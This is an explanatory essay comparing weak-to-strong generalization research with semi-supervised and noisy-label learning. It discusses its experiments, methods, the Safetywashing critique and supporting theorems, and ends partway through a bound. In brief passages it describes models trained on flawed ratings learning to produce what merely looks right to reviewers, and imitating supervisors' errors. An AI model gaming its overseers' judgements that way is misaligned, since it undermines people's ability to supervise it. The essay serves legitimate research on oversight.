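# Is weak-to-strong generalization research label-efficient learning under another name?

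## Weak-to-strong generalization and the charge against it

In weak-to-strong generalization research, AI safety researchers train a capable model on the answers of a less capable one, mistakes included, and measure how far the capable model outperforms its teacher. A team at OpenAI introduced the approach in December 2023 as a stand-in for a problem that developers expect to face later, when people must supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully judge. A sceptic can read the same experiments as ordinary machine learning with cheap labels, and conclude that the research mainly makes ordinary training cheaper.

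Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard method for steering language models. People compare pairs of a model's answers and mark the better one, and further training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. This works as long as people can tell which answer is better. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) ask what happens when people can't. Their example is a model that writes a million lines of very complicated code. A reviewer could not reliably tell whether the code follows the user's instructions or is safe to run. The reviewer could still rate such code, but some ratings would be wrong, and a model trained on them might learn to produce what looks right to the reviewer.

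In OpenAI's announcement of 14 December 2023, *Weak-to-strong generalization*, the team approached the problem of people supervising superhuman systems by studying whether small models can supervise large ones. The small model stands in for the person and the large one for the superhuman system. This is useful because the experimenters, unlike the people in the real problem, have the correct answers and can check the results. Jan Leike, a co-author of the paper, wrote in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* that he wants to draw out of the strong model whatever training on correct answers would have drawn out. For instance, one might train a model to tell the truth on questions that people can answer, and hope that it applies the same concept to questions that they can't.

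### The three-step experiment

Burns and colleagues proceed as follows.

1. They take a small pretrained model and fine-tune it (train it further, on one task) on correct labels, meaning labels from ground truth. This is the weak supervisor. It then labels a fresh batch of examples, and its answers, errors and all, are the weak labels.
2. They fine-tune a much larger pretrained model on the weak labels alone. This is the strong student.
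3. They fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels. The accuracy of this copy is the strong ceiling, a rough measure of what the large model can do when poor supervision isn't holding it back.

For the language tasks, each dataset is split in two. The weak supervisor trains on the first half with correct labels, then labels the second half, and the student trains on those labels. Any practitioner would straight away train the large model on the first half too, but the experiment deliberately rules this out because that half is there only to produce a supervisor of a certain weakness. A human supervisor would already have that competence and would have no correct labels to pass on.

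The student has no obvious reason to do better than its supervisor. Training rewards it for reproducing the weak labels, and Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data, plain training should lead to perfect imitation. The danger is imitable errors, which are supervisor mistakes that follow a pattern the student can learn. If a supervisor approves every long answer, a student can learn that long answers are correct as easily as it can learn the real rule.

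Weak labels might be enough because the large model already learned a great deal in pretraining, the long first stage of training in which a language model learns to predict text. A model that can write complicated code presumably has some internal grasp of whether code does what the user asked. If so, the weak labels only have to indicate which task people want done, not teach the model how to do it. The field calls this elicitation, which means getting a model to use knowledge it already has.

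The score for all this is the performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the distance between the weak supervisor and the strong ceiling that the student covers:

PGR = (student accuracy − weak accuracy) / (strong ceiling − weak accuracy)

A student scores 0 if it does no better than its supervisor and 1 if it does as well as it would have with correct labels.

One of the paper's smaller experiments used images. The weak supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, which labelled photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of images sorted into categories. The student was a much newer network, pretrained with DINO, a method that learns from images without labels. The team froze this network, trained only a linear classifier on top of it using 40,000 images, and tested the result on 10,000 others. AlexNet got 56.6% right. The student got 64.2% with AlexNet's labels and 74.9%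 with correct labels, which was the ceiling. With AlexNet's labels, the student therefore gained 7.6 of a possible 18.3 points over AlexNet, or about 42%.

Burns and colleagues also tried a different DINO network, whose ceiling was only 63.7%. Trained on AlexNet's labels, it reached 60.7%, a PGR of about 0.58. That is higher than the 0.42 above, although this student got fewer images right. PGR measures how much of a model's ability the weak labels brought out, so a model with a low ceiling can still score well.

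Computing a PGR requires correct labels, because the ceiling depends on them. Every PGR therefore comes from an ordinary setting, a task for which people can get correct labels with enough effort. Burns and colleagues checked their students against the correct labels many times while developing their methods, though they held out GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks. A person supervising a superhuman system could not make such checks.

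### What plain fine-tuning recovered in 2023

The team used models from the GPT-4 family, spanning seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute, for the main experiments. The models and results are now dated, but later work starts from them. "Plain" fine-tuning means training on the weak labels with no special technique to counter their errors.

The language tasks came from 22 public datasets, all recast as yes-or-no questions. Students beat their supervisors in almost every case, and larger students recovered more of the gap. Burns and colleagues state in their introduction that GPT-4, trained on the labels of a GPT-2-level supervisor, typically recovered about half of the gap. Later they give a median of about 25% for the smallest supervisor and the largest student. The two figures seem to describe the same pairing, or nearly the same, but Burns and colleagues never reconcile them.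 "About half" is probably safest as a description of the largest students across a range of supervisors.

Results were weaker on chess puzzles, where the models had to name the best move. PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors. It could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size, but for any given supervisor it was lower for larger students, which is a problem if the aim is to supervise ever larger models. Some students did worse than the same model without fine-tuning. Their pretraining data had included games by players rated 1800 or higher, so presumably the large models could already find decent moves, and training on a weak supervisor's labels made them worse.

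The poorest results came from reward modeling. A reward model predicts which of two answers a person would prefer, and developers then train the assistant to score well with it. Here students recovered roughly 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%, even when the two models were close in size. For the safety argument this result matters more than the other two, because the reward model is the place where human judgement enters RLHF. Burns and colleagues concluded that plain RLHF will probably scale poorly to superhuman models. (They also tried remedies, among them an added loss term that rewards the student for confidence in its own answers, and no single remedy worked in every setting.)

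Burns and colleagues compared fine-tuning with prompting on seven of the language tasks and found that, for the largest models, five correctly labelled examples in the prompt were often about as good as fine-tuning. The knowledge was easy to elicit, so it is unclear how much the weak labels contributed. They call the underlying worry pretraining leakage. Web text contains human answers to questions much like these, whereas the special knowledge of a superhuman model might never have appeared in any text. Their image experiment was a partial answer. The DINO networks had never seen a category label and could not be prompted, yet the students still recovered around half of the gap. This one small experiment with linear classifiers shows that leakage isn't the whole explanation, but leaves open how much of the language result it accounts for.

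Other groups have since repeated and extended the setup. EleutherAI, a research group that works with open models, used the same three steps with small models and scored them by how reliably a classifier ranks a true case above a false one, instead of by accuracy. Shi, Cheng and colleagues found in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* that strong students overfit markedly to weak supervision, because a model that fits its training data well also fits the wrong labels in it. Imitation of the supervisor's errors is therefore a practical problem as well as a theoretical one. *Trust Functions* (2026) lists training methods proposed in response, such as filtering the weak labels before a round of preference training, pooling several supervisors, or building chains in which each student supervises the next. Filtering, pooling and retraining in rounds would be familiar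 to someone who had worked on cheap labels before 2023.

### The older fields

Labels cost money because somebody has to make them. Label-efficient learning is a convenient name for any method that reaches a given accuracy with fewer or cheaper labels. Several older fields fall wholly or partly under it, and a spam filter can illustrate them all.

Semi-supervised learning uses a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. Say a user has marked 200 emails as spam or not spam and left another 50,000 unmarked. The unmarked emails still carry information. If they fall into two clumps, and most of the marked spam sits in one of them, then the line between spam and other mail probably runs between the clumps.

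Noisy-label learning uses labels some of which are wrong. Now all 50,000 emails are marked, but by hurried users. Random slips do limited harm as long as they are a minority, since no rule predicts them and a filter trained on enough emails averages over them. It is worse if users regularly mark newsletters they signed up for as spam, because the filter will learn that newsletters are spam. Burns and colleagues place weak-to-strong generalization in this harder category. A weak model's mistakes depend on the example, so they are more like the mismarked newsletters than the random slips.

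Self-training means training a model on its own predictions, or on those of an earlier model. An engineer trains a filter on the 200 marked emails, runs it over the other 50,000, keeps the predictions with the highest confidence and trains on them as if they were human labels. These are called pseudo-labels. This can improve the filter considerably, but it can also reinforce its original mistakes.

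In distillation, one model (the student) trains on the outputs of another (the teacher), usually so that a small, cheap model learns to imitate a large, expensive one. For example, an email provider whose excellent filter is too big for a phone may train a small filter to copy it. In the weak-to-strong setup, the provider instead uses its old, crude filter to label mail for a large new language model, and the training fails if the large model only learns to imitate that filter.

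Burns and colleagues describe weak-to-strong learning as a special type of weakly supervised learning (training on unreliable labels), and they expect many semi-supervised methods to carry over. They know of two earlier papers in which the student was at least as capable as the teacher, and note that in both, the student started from random weights and had correct labels to learn from. They claim novelty for their setting, which combines a very weak supervisor, a student that has already learned a great deal, and a gap between them that they compare to the one between third and twelfth grade.

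### Three claims in one charge

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) raise a similar charge against scalable oversight, the wider effort to reliably supervise systems that people can't fully evaluate. The title refers to presenting capability gains as safety gains. They list intuitive arguments for and against the field, though they distrust such arguments on either side. One is that developers will eventually need better-than-human labels just to keep improving their models, so work on supplying those labels is capabilities research that happens to come late.

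Ren and colleagues took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 standard benchmarks and extracted the single direction along which the models differ most, which gave each model one score for general capability. They then correlated this score with the same models' scores on two datasets common in oversight experiments. The correlation was 77.7% for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 88.8% for QuALITY, which tests the understanding of long passages. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 67.5% on average. Ren and colleagues concluded that many oversight methods are general capability work under a new name.

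Ren and colleagues did not test weak-to-strong generalization, but their point extends easily to it. HellaSwag and PIQA, two of the 22 language datasets in the OpenAI experiments, are among the 12 benchmarks that define their capability score. Four more of the 22 come from the ETHICS benchmark, which correlates with that score at 82.2%. So a good part of the language suite tests ordinary ability.

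This settles less than it seems to, because a correlation across models means only that more capable models do better on a test. PGR compares each student with the ceiling of the same model, so a more capable base model doesn't automatically raise PGR, and in chess it lowered PGR. Researchers can learn about supervision from a test of ordinary ability, just as one can learn about teaching from an arithmetic exam. To judge whether what they learn carries over, it helps to separate the charge into three claims, each of which can be true or false independently of the others.

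The easiest claim to check is that the methods are the same. One can compare the algorithms to see whether they differ in more than terminology, compare what the theorems assume, and check whether a wide search for new methods finds any without an older counterpart. Burns and colleagues have already granted part of this claim, and on its own it is a weak objection, because an old method may be the right one for a new problem.

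A different claim is that the methods have direct value in ordinary training. This is true if a developer who could buy correct labels does better to use weak ones. To show this, the strong model must beat not only its weak supervisor but also the same strong model trained on the correct labels that went into making the supervisor, or on as many as the same money would buy. If a few hundred correct labels improve the strong model more than 50,000 weak ones, a method with a high PGR still has no commercial value. Experiments that vary the number of correct labels provide direct evidence, as do records of which methods developers use. Burns and colleagues counted usefulness with present-day models among the advantages of their setup.

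The most serious claim is that the research gives no particular help with superhuman systems. Evidence on this has to come from differences between the experiment and the future problem. One difference is leakage, and Burns and colleagues name another, imitation saliency. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, so they may find human errors much easier to imitate than today's large models find a small model's errors. Burns and colleagues say that both differences may make present results look too good. Experiments that deliberately make the supervisor's errors easy to imitate would bear on the claim, and so would methods that succeed even though people chose them without looking at correct labels.

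Weak-to-strong generalization research is "label-efficient learning under another name" only if its methods are old and do nothing special for supervising superhuman models. A semi-supervised technique might have no commercial value, because correct labels are cheap wherever it works, but still be the best method available when correct labels can't be bought. Another method might both cut the cost of training today and help future supervisors.

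That last combination is awkward because it involves what is known as a capability externality, a gain in general AI capability that safety research causes as a side effect. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) explains the idea with three models. Model B improves on model A only in some safety metric. Model C improves on A in the same metric and in general capability as well. C's extra capability is the externality, and since capability can help or harm safety, it is unclear whether C makes anyone safer than A did. The paper does not treat capability as bad in itself, but it recommends that safety researchers report both effects and improve safety by more than it would have improved by default.

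The externality of weak-to-strong methods depends on whether anyone can supply correct labels. When a developer can afford correct labels, the student usually ends up below the strong ceiling, so these methods produce a cheaper model but not a better one. When nobody can supply them, the same methods could give the developer an ability that was previously out of reach, and the safety case rests on this same situation. How much of that gain goes to safety depends on what people choose to elicit. Burns and colleagues have in mind judgements such as whether a statement is true or whether a piece of code is safe to execute, but a developer could use the same three steps to elicit better code instead.

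## How the methods compare with semi-supervised and noisy-label learning

Burns and colleagues tried about a dozen techniques to improve on plain fine-tuning. Three clearly helped: a confidence loss on the language tasks, a chain of intermediate models on chess, and extra training on unlabelled text for reward modeling. All three resemble earlier methods, so it matters how much of each was new in 2023 and whether researchers have since added anything newer.

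### The confidence loss

In plain fine-tuning, the weak label is the training target. On the language tasks this label is a probability, so 0.3 means that the weak supervisor gives a yes a 30% chance. Training moves the student's own probability towards that number. The confidence loss changes only the target:

target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × the student's own hardened prediction

A hardened prediction is one rounded to 0 or 1, and α is the share of the target that comes from the student.

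Suppose the weak label is 0.3, the student's prediction is 0.8, and the right answer is yes. Plain fine-tuning moves the student's prediction towards 0.3, the supervisor's mistake. With the confidence loss and α at 0.75, the student's 0.8 rounds up to 1 and the target becomes 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the student's answer stays at yes and its confidence rises slightly. With α at 0.5, the target would be 0.65, which lowers the student's confidence but still leaves its answer at yes.

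A student that starts out wrong may stay wrong, so Burns and colleagues start α, the weight on the student's own predictions, at 0. They raise it steadily over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The student presumably learns from the weak labels what the task is before its own predictions begin to count. They also adjust the cut-off for rounding in every batch so that exactly half of the student's predictions round to 1, which keeps the student from answering yes to everything. This adjustment requires knowing that half of the right answers are yes, and it is practical only for tasks with few possible answers. It usually made little difference but helped a lot in a few settings.

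The basic formula for the confidence loss had appeared nine years earlier in *Training Deep Neural Networks on Noisy Labels with Bootstrapping* (Reed, Lee and colleagues, 2014), which trained image networks on labels that were partly wrong or missing. In the paper's "hard" version, the target is a mixture of the given label, with weight β, and the network's own rounded prediction, with weight 1 − β. Substituting 1 − α for β gives the confidence loss without its gradual start and moving cut-off. Burns and colleagues cite the paper and rewrite their own loss in this form. Reed and colleagues were also open about wanting cheaper data, and concluded that developers might benefit from collecting more images at a lower price, since annotators would no longer have to be so thorough. Their largest improvement came in finding people in photographs where some people had no label. Average precision,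 a standard score for such detectors, rose from 30.9% to 44.6%.

A "soft" version uses the network's unrounded probabilities. Reed and colleagues note that it is equivalent to entropy minimization, a semi-supervised learning technique that Grandvalet and Bengio proposed in 2004 in *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization*. Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is. For a yes-or-no question, it is highest at a probability of 0.5 and zero at 0 or 1. The classifier learns from a few correctly labelled examples in the usual way, while on the unlabelled examples training favours confident predictions, whichever class they pick. The technique assumes that the classes are well separated, like the two clumps in the spam example, so a classifier that is uncertain about many examples has probably drawn its boundary in the wrong place. A weight called λ sets how much the unlabelled examples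 count, and ordinary self-training is the special case where λ is 1. Grandvalet and Bengio suggest raising λ slowly during training, much as α rises in the confidence loss.

They also compared their classifier with one that ignored the unlabelled examples and with one that had every correct label. The performance of the latter, which they called "crystal ball" performance, is something like a strong ceiling. Over a series of simulated tests, the average error rate was 14.9% without the unlabelled examples, 14.1% with them, and 10.4% with all the labels. By the PGR formula, the unlabelled examples recovered about 18% of the gap.

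The clearest difference from this older work is how much weight the supplied label gets. On handwritten digits, Reed and colleagues' hard version worked best with a weight of 0.8 on the supplied label and 0.2 on the network's own prediction. Burns and colleagues give the weak label a weight as low as 0.25. This difference makes sense because the digit network learned about digits only from the same noisy labels, so its predictions were a poor basis for correcting them, whereas the strong student's predictions also draw on pretraining.

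Another difference is that Grandvalet and Bengio could choose λ by checking it against correct labels. In one of their tests, the unlabelled examples carried no useful information, so they got a λ close to zero, and the classifier did almost as well as it would have without those examples. Nobody supervising a superhuman system could check α this way. Burns and colleagues tuned their methods on smaller models and eight of the datasets, where they had correct labels, and used the same settings for the rest.

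The confidence loss helped most when the student was much larger than its supervisor. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. Students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, and in a handful of the most successful cases a student agreed with the correct labels more often than with the weak labels it had trained on. But smaller students did slightly worse than with plain fine-tuning. The loss also helped little, or did some harm, when supervisor and student were close in size, and on datasets where larger models do worse even with correct labels.

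Later tests on other models have been less impressive. Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used Qwen-14B, an open model from 2023, as the student on three of the same datasets. With GPT-2 as the supervisor, the confidence loss raised PGR from 46% to 61% on SciQ (science questions) and from 21% to 27% on CosmosQA (commonsense questions about a passage). On BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), it lowered PGR from 4% to −11%, which means the student was less accurate than GPT-2. With a stronger supervisor, Qwen-1.8B, PGR rose on SciQ and BoolQ and stayed at 21% on CosmosQA. These results don't contradict the original ones, because a 14-billion-parameter student is much smaller than GPT-4 and the original gains came at the largest gaps between supervisor and student. But the "nearly 80%" figure is probably best treated as a result about one family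 of models.

### A chain of intermediate models

In alignment research, "bootstrapping" instead means aligning a slightly superhuman model first, using it to align a smarter one, and continuing upwards. Researchers had long discussed this idea when Burns and colleagues tried it on chess puzzles, where plain fine-tuning recovered less of the gap for larger students. The weak supervisor labeled puzzles for a somewhat larger model, which labeled puzzles for a still larger one, and so on up to the final student. Each chain had two intermediate models, and each step used a fresh set of 50,000 puzzles.

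The chain raised PGR, most of all for the largest students. Accuracy kept climbing as the gap grew, whereas with a single jump it had flattened out. In early tests, the same procedure brought only small gains on the language tasks and none on reward modeling. This is roughly what one would expect, because PGR didn't fall in those two settings as the gap widened, so there was little to gain from replacing one large step with several small ones.

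Repeated self-training works in much the same way. Reed and colleagues trace it to a 1995 method by David Yarowsky for identifying which meaning a word has in a sentence, such as whether "bank" means a riverside or a financial firm. The method starts from a few labelled sentences, labels many others, derives new rules from the enlarged collection, and repeats until the rules stop changing. However, the learner stays the same size throughout. Noisy Student, an image-classification method that Xie and colleagues published in 2020, is closer to weak-to-strong generalization. It is one of the two earlier cases Burns and colleagues know of in which the student is at least as capable as its teacher.

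Unlike the student in Noisy Student, each model after the weak supervisor in the chess chain is already pretrained and gets no ground-truth labels. If one model labels a puzzle with a wrong move, the next can correct it only by using its own knowledge of chess. The labelling procedure comes from the older methods, but here it depends on knowledge that their students didn't have.

### Generative fine-tuning

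For reward modeling, the most useful technique was to start by training the large model on the preference data without the preference labels. Burns and colleagues trained it to predict the text of the conversations and the candidate replies, good and bad alike, and then trained it on the weak labels. They reasoned that predicting relevant text makes the relevant concepts more prominent inside the model. Earlier researchers had observed this in a language model trained to predict online reviews, which learned to represent whether a review was favourable without any labels.

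This raised PGR by roughly 10–20%. When the team also stopped training when accuracy on correct labels peaked, PGR reached about 30–40%, close to the results on chess and the language tasks. They describe that kind of stopping as cheating because it relies on correct labels.

Generative fine-tuning is a simple form of semi-supervised learning in which the model trains first on unlabelled examples and then on labels. Burns and colleagues cite a 2015 paper by Dai and Le for it, and note that developers already built reward models by starting from a model fine-tuned on examples of good replies. The procedure doesn't depend on the labels being weak. It also improved the models trained on correct labels, so the team had to raise the strong ceiling before computing PGR. A developer with plenty of correct labels would therefore want this step too.

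Leakage is another complication. Some of the replies came from people or stronger models, so the student may have learned things from that text that nobody could show a superhuman model.

### Borrowed methods that did not help

Burns and colleagues tried several standard noisy-label learning methods on weak-to-strong generalization, and most had no effect. If weak-to-strong generalization were only a noisy-label problem, these methods should have worked.

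One method filtered the weak labels by confidence, as in the spam example, keeping only the 5–20% of examples in each class on which the weak supervisor was most confident. This helped when the weak labels were very poor, around 60% correct, but not once they were 70–80% correct. Generalized cross-entropy, a loss function designed for noisy labels, was no better than the ordinary one. Adding random noise to the weak labels made them harder for the student to imitate, especially early in training, but did not raise final accuracy.

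Data augmentation, which is common in semi-supervised learning with images, did no better. The student rephrased each question, and training rewarded it for giving the same answer to both versions. Averaging the model's weights over training did not help, and neither did common ways of limiting how far a model can adapt to its training data, such as dropout, stronger weight decay and low-rank updates.

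A possible explanation is that many of these tools are meant to stop a network from fitting wrong labels too closely, and the large students were already fairly bad at fitting them. Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed with their supervisor's mistakes less often than smaller ones, despite having more capacity to copy them. Earlier work on distillation had also found that networks struggle to match one another's predictions. Burns and colleagues suggest that preventing such overfitting could matter more when a student can fit the weak labels well, which might happen if the supervisor's errors are easy to imitate.

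But these tests were preliminary, and the OpenAI team did not tune each method carefully. Lang and colleagues later tested a different noise-robust loss, which other researchers had proposed in 2025. It uses reverse KL divergence, which measures the mismatch between student and weak label in the opposite direction from the usual loss. It beat plain fine-tuning in all six combinations of dataset and supervisor, by about 2 to 16 points of PGR. So the negative result from 2023 applies to the particular loss that the OpenAI team tried, and is weaker evidence about noise-robust losses in general.

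Burns and colleagues also tried penalizing unsure predictions directly, which is closer to what Grandvalet and Bengio did. In full fine-tuning, this generally worked less well than the confidence loss with its rounded predictions. Reed and colleagues had found the same ranking in 2014. When they classified facial expressions, ordinary training got 85.3% right, the soft version 85.6% and the hard (rounded) version 86.8%. This favours the sceptic, because someone who knew the older paper could have guessed which variant to try first.

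### Selective use of weak labels

The confidence loss applies the same mixture to every example. Lang and colleagues decide for each question whether to use the weak label. If the strong student's own answer is probably correct, the student trains on that answer. Otherwise it trains on an adjusted weak label.

To make that decision, they train a classifier inside the student to estimate the probability that the student's answer is right. The student answers questions from a different dataset, ARC, which has correct labels, and the classifier learns from whether each answer was right. In one example, the classifier estimated 99.6% for a question whose answer was "cancer", about the disease that results when the cell cycle is no longer regulated. It estimated 12.7% for one that offered "respiratory sacs" as the name of the little sacs at the ends of the bronchioles. Any question with an estimate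 above 80% gets the student's own label.

The weak labels on the remaining questions go through graph smoothing. Each question gets a new label that is 90% its old one and 10% a weighted average of the labels in the same batch, with the most weight on questions the model represents most similarly. If a weak label is 0.3 and the weighted average is 0.9, the new label is 0.36. Lang and colleagues openly borrow this step from semi-supervised learning, where it is standard to assume that similar examples have similar labels.

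They also tested partial versions of the method. The table gives PGR in per cent, with Qwen-1.8B as the supervisor and Qwen-14B as the student.

| Version | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 45 | 18 | 21 |
| Confidence loss | 59 | 33 | 21 |
| Graph smoothing only | 63 | 31 | 21 |
| Classifier trained but not used to choose labels | 64 | 33 | 30 |
| Classifier chooses labels, no smoothing | 67 | 38 | 38 |
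| Full method | 71 | 41 | 45 |

The full method scored highest on every dataset, but results from its partial versions suggest that label selection was not the only reason. On SciQ and BoolQ, smoothing alone produced more than half of the improvement over plain fine-tuning. So did training the classifier and then ignoring its output, which changes nothing except that the student sees correct labels from ARC. CosmosQA was the only dataset where most of the gain depended on choosing between labels. The differences are also smaller in accuracy than in PGR. On SciQ, the full method got 90.6% right and the best competing method 89.6%. Because the supervisor and ceiling were less than ten points apart, that one point of accuracy equals about ten points of PGR.

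Selective training closely resembles the self-training step of keeping the most confident predictions, but it uses a trained classifier to decide which ones to keep. A classifier trained on correct labels for easy questions could in principle help on questions that nobody can label, provided that it still works on them. Lang and colleagues tested this by training the classifier on ARC alone and scoring how well it separated questions that the student got right from those it got wrong, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. It scored 89 on SciQ, about 80 on BoolQ and CosmosQA, 64 on a harder commonsense dataset and 48 on grade-school mathematics. Lang and colleagues call this decent generalization, but the classifier did no better than chance on mathematics, and a supervisor would most need to know whether to trust the student on hard questions.

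### Critiques in place of labels

Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, make a more radical change by having the weak model comment on the strong model's answers instead of providing labels. A critic that can't solve a problem may still identify a missing condition or a boundary case that needs checking.

In the first experiments, which involved no training, the strong model answered, the weak model criticized the answer, and the strong model revised it. On 60 problems from a mathematics competition, Qwen3-8B got 71.7% right alone and 75% after critiques from Qwen3-1.7B, a gain of two problems. Qwen3-1.7B got only 40% right on its own. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, a 14-billion-parameter model improved from 61.6% to 72.1% with critiques from a 3.8-billion-parameter model.

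Most of the IFEval gain may have come from the chance to revise rather than from the critiques' content. Jin and colleagues also tested the method with critiques chosen because they had turned a right answer into a wrong one, where they could find any. Given 16 attempts per task, the strong model succeeded at least once on 77.8% of tasks when working alone, 90.8% with ordinary critiques, and 88.0% with these harmful ones. On GPQA Diamond, a subset of the GPQA science questions, the harmful critiques eliminated the gain, so the content of the critiques mattered there.

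The training method then tries to give the student the benefit of critiques without needing them at test time. It repeats these steps in every round:

1. The student writes eight answers to each training question, and the weak critic comments on each.
2. The student revises each answer in the light of the comment. The comment survives only if the revised answer is correct and the comment is relevant and useful as guidance.
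3. The student, without seeing the comment, trains to match the word-by-word predictions that it makes when it does see the comment.

On IFEval, average accuracy rose from 61.6% to a peak of 68.7% and was still at that level when training ended. On GPQA science questions, a smaller student rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell back to 39.3% by the last round. With 121 test questions, that final gain is little more than one question. Jin and colleagues compare the trained student only with the same student before training. They report no PGR and no student trained on ordinary weak labels, so their results don't show whether critiques are better training material than labels.

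Neither semi-supervised nor noisy-label learning has a close counterpart to a critique, because both fields assume that supervision comes as labels. The training steps do resemble existing methods, though. The last step is a form of distillation in which the student, when shown the critique, acts as its own teacher. Jin and colleagues also mention earlier methods that fine-tune a model on its own successful reasoning.

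The larger problem is that the filtering step needs the correct answer to every training question. Anyone with those answers could train on them directly, and they wouldn't be available to someone supervising a superhuman system. In its present form, the method therefore does not reduce the number of correct labels needed or show that weak critics can supervise a strong model on their own. A more informative experiment would have the weak model, or the student itself, decide which critiques to keep.

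### What remains of the difference

If we compare only the procedures, the sceptic is mostly right, because the methods from 2023 and the selective method are modified versions of old techniques. Critique-based training is the only method here that changes the kind of supervision.

| Method | Older counterpart | Real difference |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence loss | Hard bootstrapping for noisy labels; entropy minimization | The student's own prediction gets up to 0.75 of the weight, against 0.2 in the digit experiment of Reed and colleagues |
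| Chain of intermediate models | Repeated self-training; Noisy Student | Each student is a larger pretrained model and trains without correct labels |
| Generative fine-tuning | Unsupervised fine-tuning before training on labels | None in the procedure |
| Selective use of weak labels | Self-training on confident predictions; graph smoothing | A classifier trained on correct labels from another dataset decides when to trust the student |
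| Critique-based training | Distillation; training on a model's own successes | The weak supervisor gives comments instead of labels, though correct answers decide which comments count |

Weak-to-strong generalization differs from semi-supervised and noisy-label learning more in its setting, above all the student's pretraining, than in its procedures. Putting a weight of 0.75 on the student's own predictions would be reckless if the student had learned only from noisy labels. Reed and colleagues warned that too much scepticism about labels risks producing a "delusional agent".

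Weak-to-strong generalization differs from semi-supervised learning in that the student trains without any labels known to be correct, while a semi-supervised classifier has a few to guide it. This does not distinguish it from noisy-label learning, since the networks that Reed and colleagues trained on corrupted digits had no clean subset either. The two newer methods partly give up this feature, because one needs correct labels on a related dataset and the other needs them on the training questions themselves.

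The errors also differ from those in the usual noisy-label experiments. In the digit experiment, a fixed rule replaced one digit's label with another's on randomly chosen images, so a smudged 7 was no more likely to be mislabeled than a clear one. A weak model's errors are more like the mismarked newsletters in the spam example, because they depend on what is being labeled. But noisy-label researchers already called such errors "instance-dependent" well before 2023, and Burns and colleagues describe their main setup as a problem of noisy labels and of concept shift, meaning that the rule behind the training labels differs from the rule people want. This kind of error therefore places weak-to-strong generalization within noisy-label learning, in a harder and less studied part of it.

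## What the theorems assume and prove

If weak-to-strong generalization differs from older fields mainly in its setting, the difference should appear in the assumptions of its theorems. Some theorems about weak labels concern how many fewer correct labels a developer needs when weak labels are available. Others concern how a student can outperform its supervisor without seeing any correct labels, and much of their mathematics comes from the theory of self-training.

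### How many correct labels weak ones can save

*Strength from Weakness* (Robinson, Jegelka and Sra, 2020) studies whether many weak labels can make up for a shortage of correct ones. The weak labels can be noisy, like a medical student's reading of a scan when a doctor's costs too much. They can also belong to a related task, like hashtags on photographs.

Training has two steps. First, a network learns to predict the weak labels, and in doing so develops an internal description of each example, called features. Then a separate predictor learns from the few correct labels, with these features as an additional input.

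Robinson and colleagues bound the excess risk, which is how much worse this predictor does than the best one available with ideal features. With only n correct labels, such bounds usually shrink in proportion to 1/√n. With enough weak labels, the bound shrinks much faster, in proportion to 1/n. That requires about n² weak labels if they are categories and the network learns the weak task at the usual rate, or about n⁴ if they are continuous quantities.

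Ignoring constants and logarithms, 100 correct labels alone give a bound of about 0.1. Adding 1,000 weak labels lowers the bound to about 0.03, and adding 10,000 instead lowers it to 0.01. Reaching 0.01 without weak labels would take about 10,000 correct labels, so in this idealized case the weak labels replace about 9,900 correct ones.

These results depend on how closely the two tasks are related. Robinson and colleagues assume that some set of features fully determines the weak label and makes the correct label highly predictable, which they formalize as the "central condition". They also assume that if changing the features does little harm to performance on the weak task, it does little harm on the target task.

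This is clearly label-efficient learning, but it isn't weak-to-strong generalization, because the theorem guarantees nothing without correct labels. The student learns features from the weak labels, then learns how to use those features from the correct ones. In the OpenAI experiments, the features come from pretraining and the student learns how to use them from the weak labels, with no later training on correct labels that could undo the supervisor's errors. A theorem about that case has to explain why the student doesn't just learn those errors.

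### Errors that are costly to copy

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024; a different Lang from the selective method's) sets out to explain two effects. In pseudolabel correction, the student's predictions contain fewer errors than the weak labels it trained on. In coverage expansion, the student does well on examples the supervisor left unlabeled, perhaps because the supervisor was unsure.

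Their example of a weak supervisor is a crude rule for labeling film reviews. The rule labels a review positive if "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" occurs more often, and otherwise gives no label. A student that only counts words can fit these labels perfectly by putting all its weight on those two words. It then repeats every mistake the rule makes and has no basis for classifying reviews in which neither word appears. A student that uses a pretrained sentence encoder can do better because it represents reviews partly by their meaning.

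For example, suppose a review calls a film "an incredible waste of two hours", and the supervisor's rule wrongly labels it positive. The rule correctly labels a paraphrase, "a horrible waste of two hours", as negative. If the student gives both reviews the same label, one of its labels must differ from the supervisor's. When most such paraphrases are labeled correctly, the student fits the supervisor's labels best by labeling all of them negative, so it doesn't copy the supervisor's error.

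Lang and colleagues turn this into a theorem. Each example has a neighbourhood, such as its fluent paraphrases. The theorem assumes that the student is robust, meaning that it mostly gives neighbours the same answer, and that the data satisfy an expansion condition. For pseudolabel correction, if a set contains a large enough share of a class's correctly labelled examples, its neighbours must include more than c times that share of the wrongly labelled ones.

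For instance, suppose 100 reviews are truly negative, the supervisor labels 80 of them correctly and 20 wrongly, and c is 0.8. Any 40 of the correctly labelled reviews are half of the 80, so their neighbours must include more than 0.8 × 50% = 40% of the 20 wrongly labelled reviews, which means at least nine. A student that gets those 40 right and gives neighbouring reviews the same answer also gets those nine right, even though their labels are wrong.

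If α is the supervisor's error rate on the class, the bound for a fully consistent student is

student error ≤ disagreement with the weak labels + α × (1 − 1.5c)

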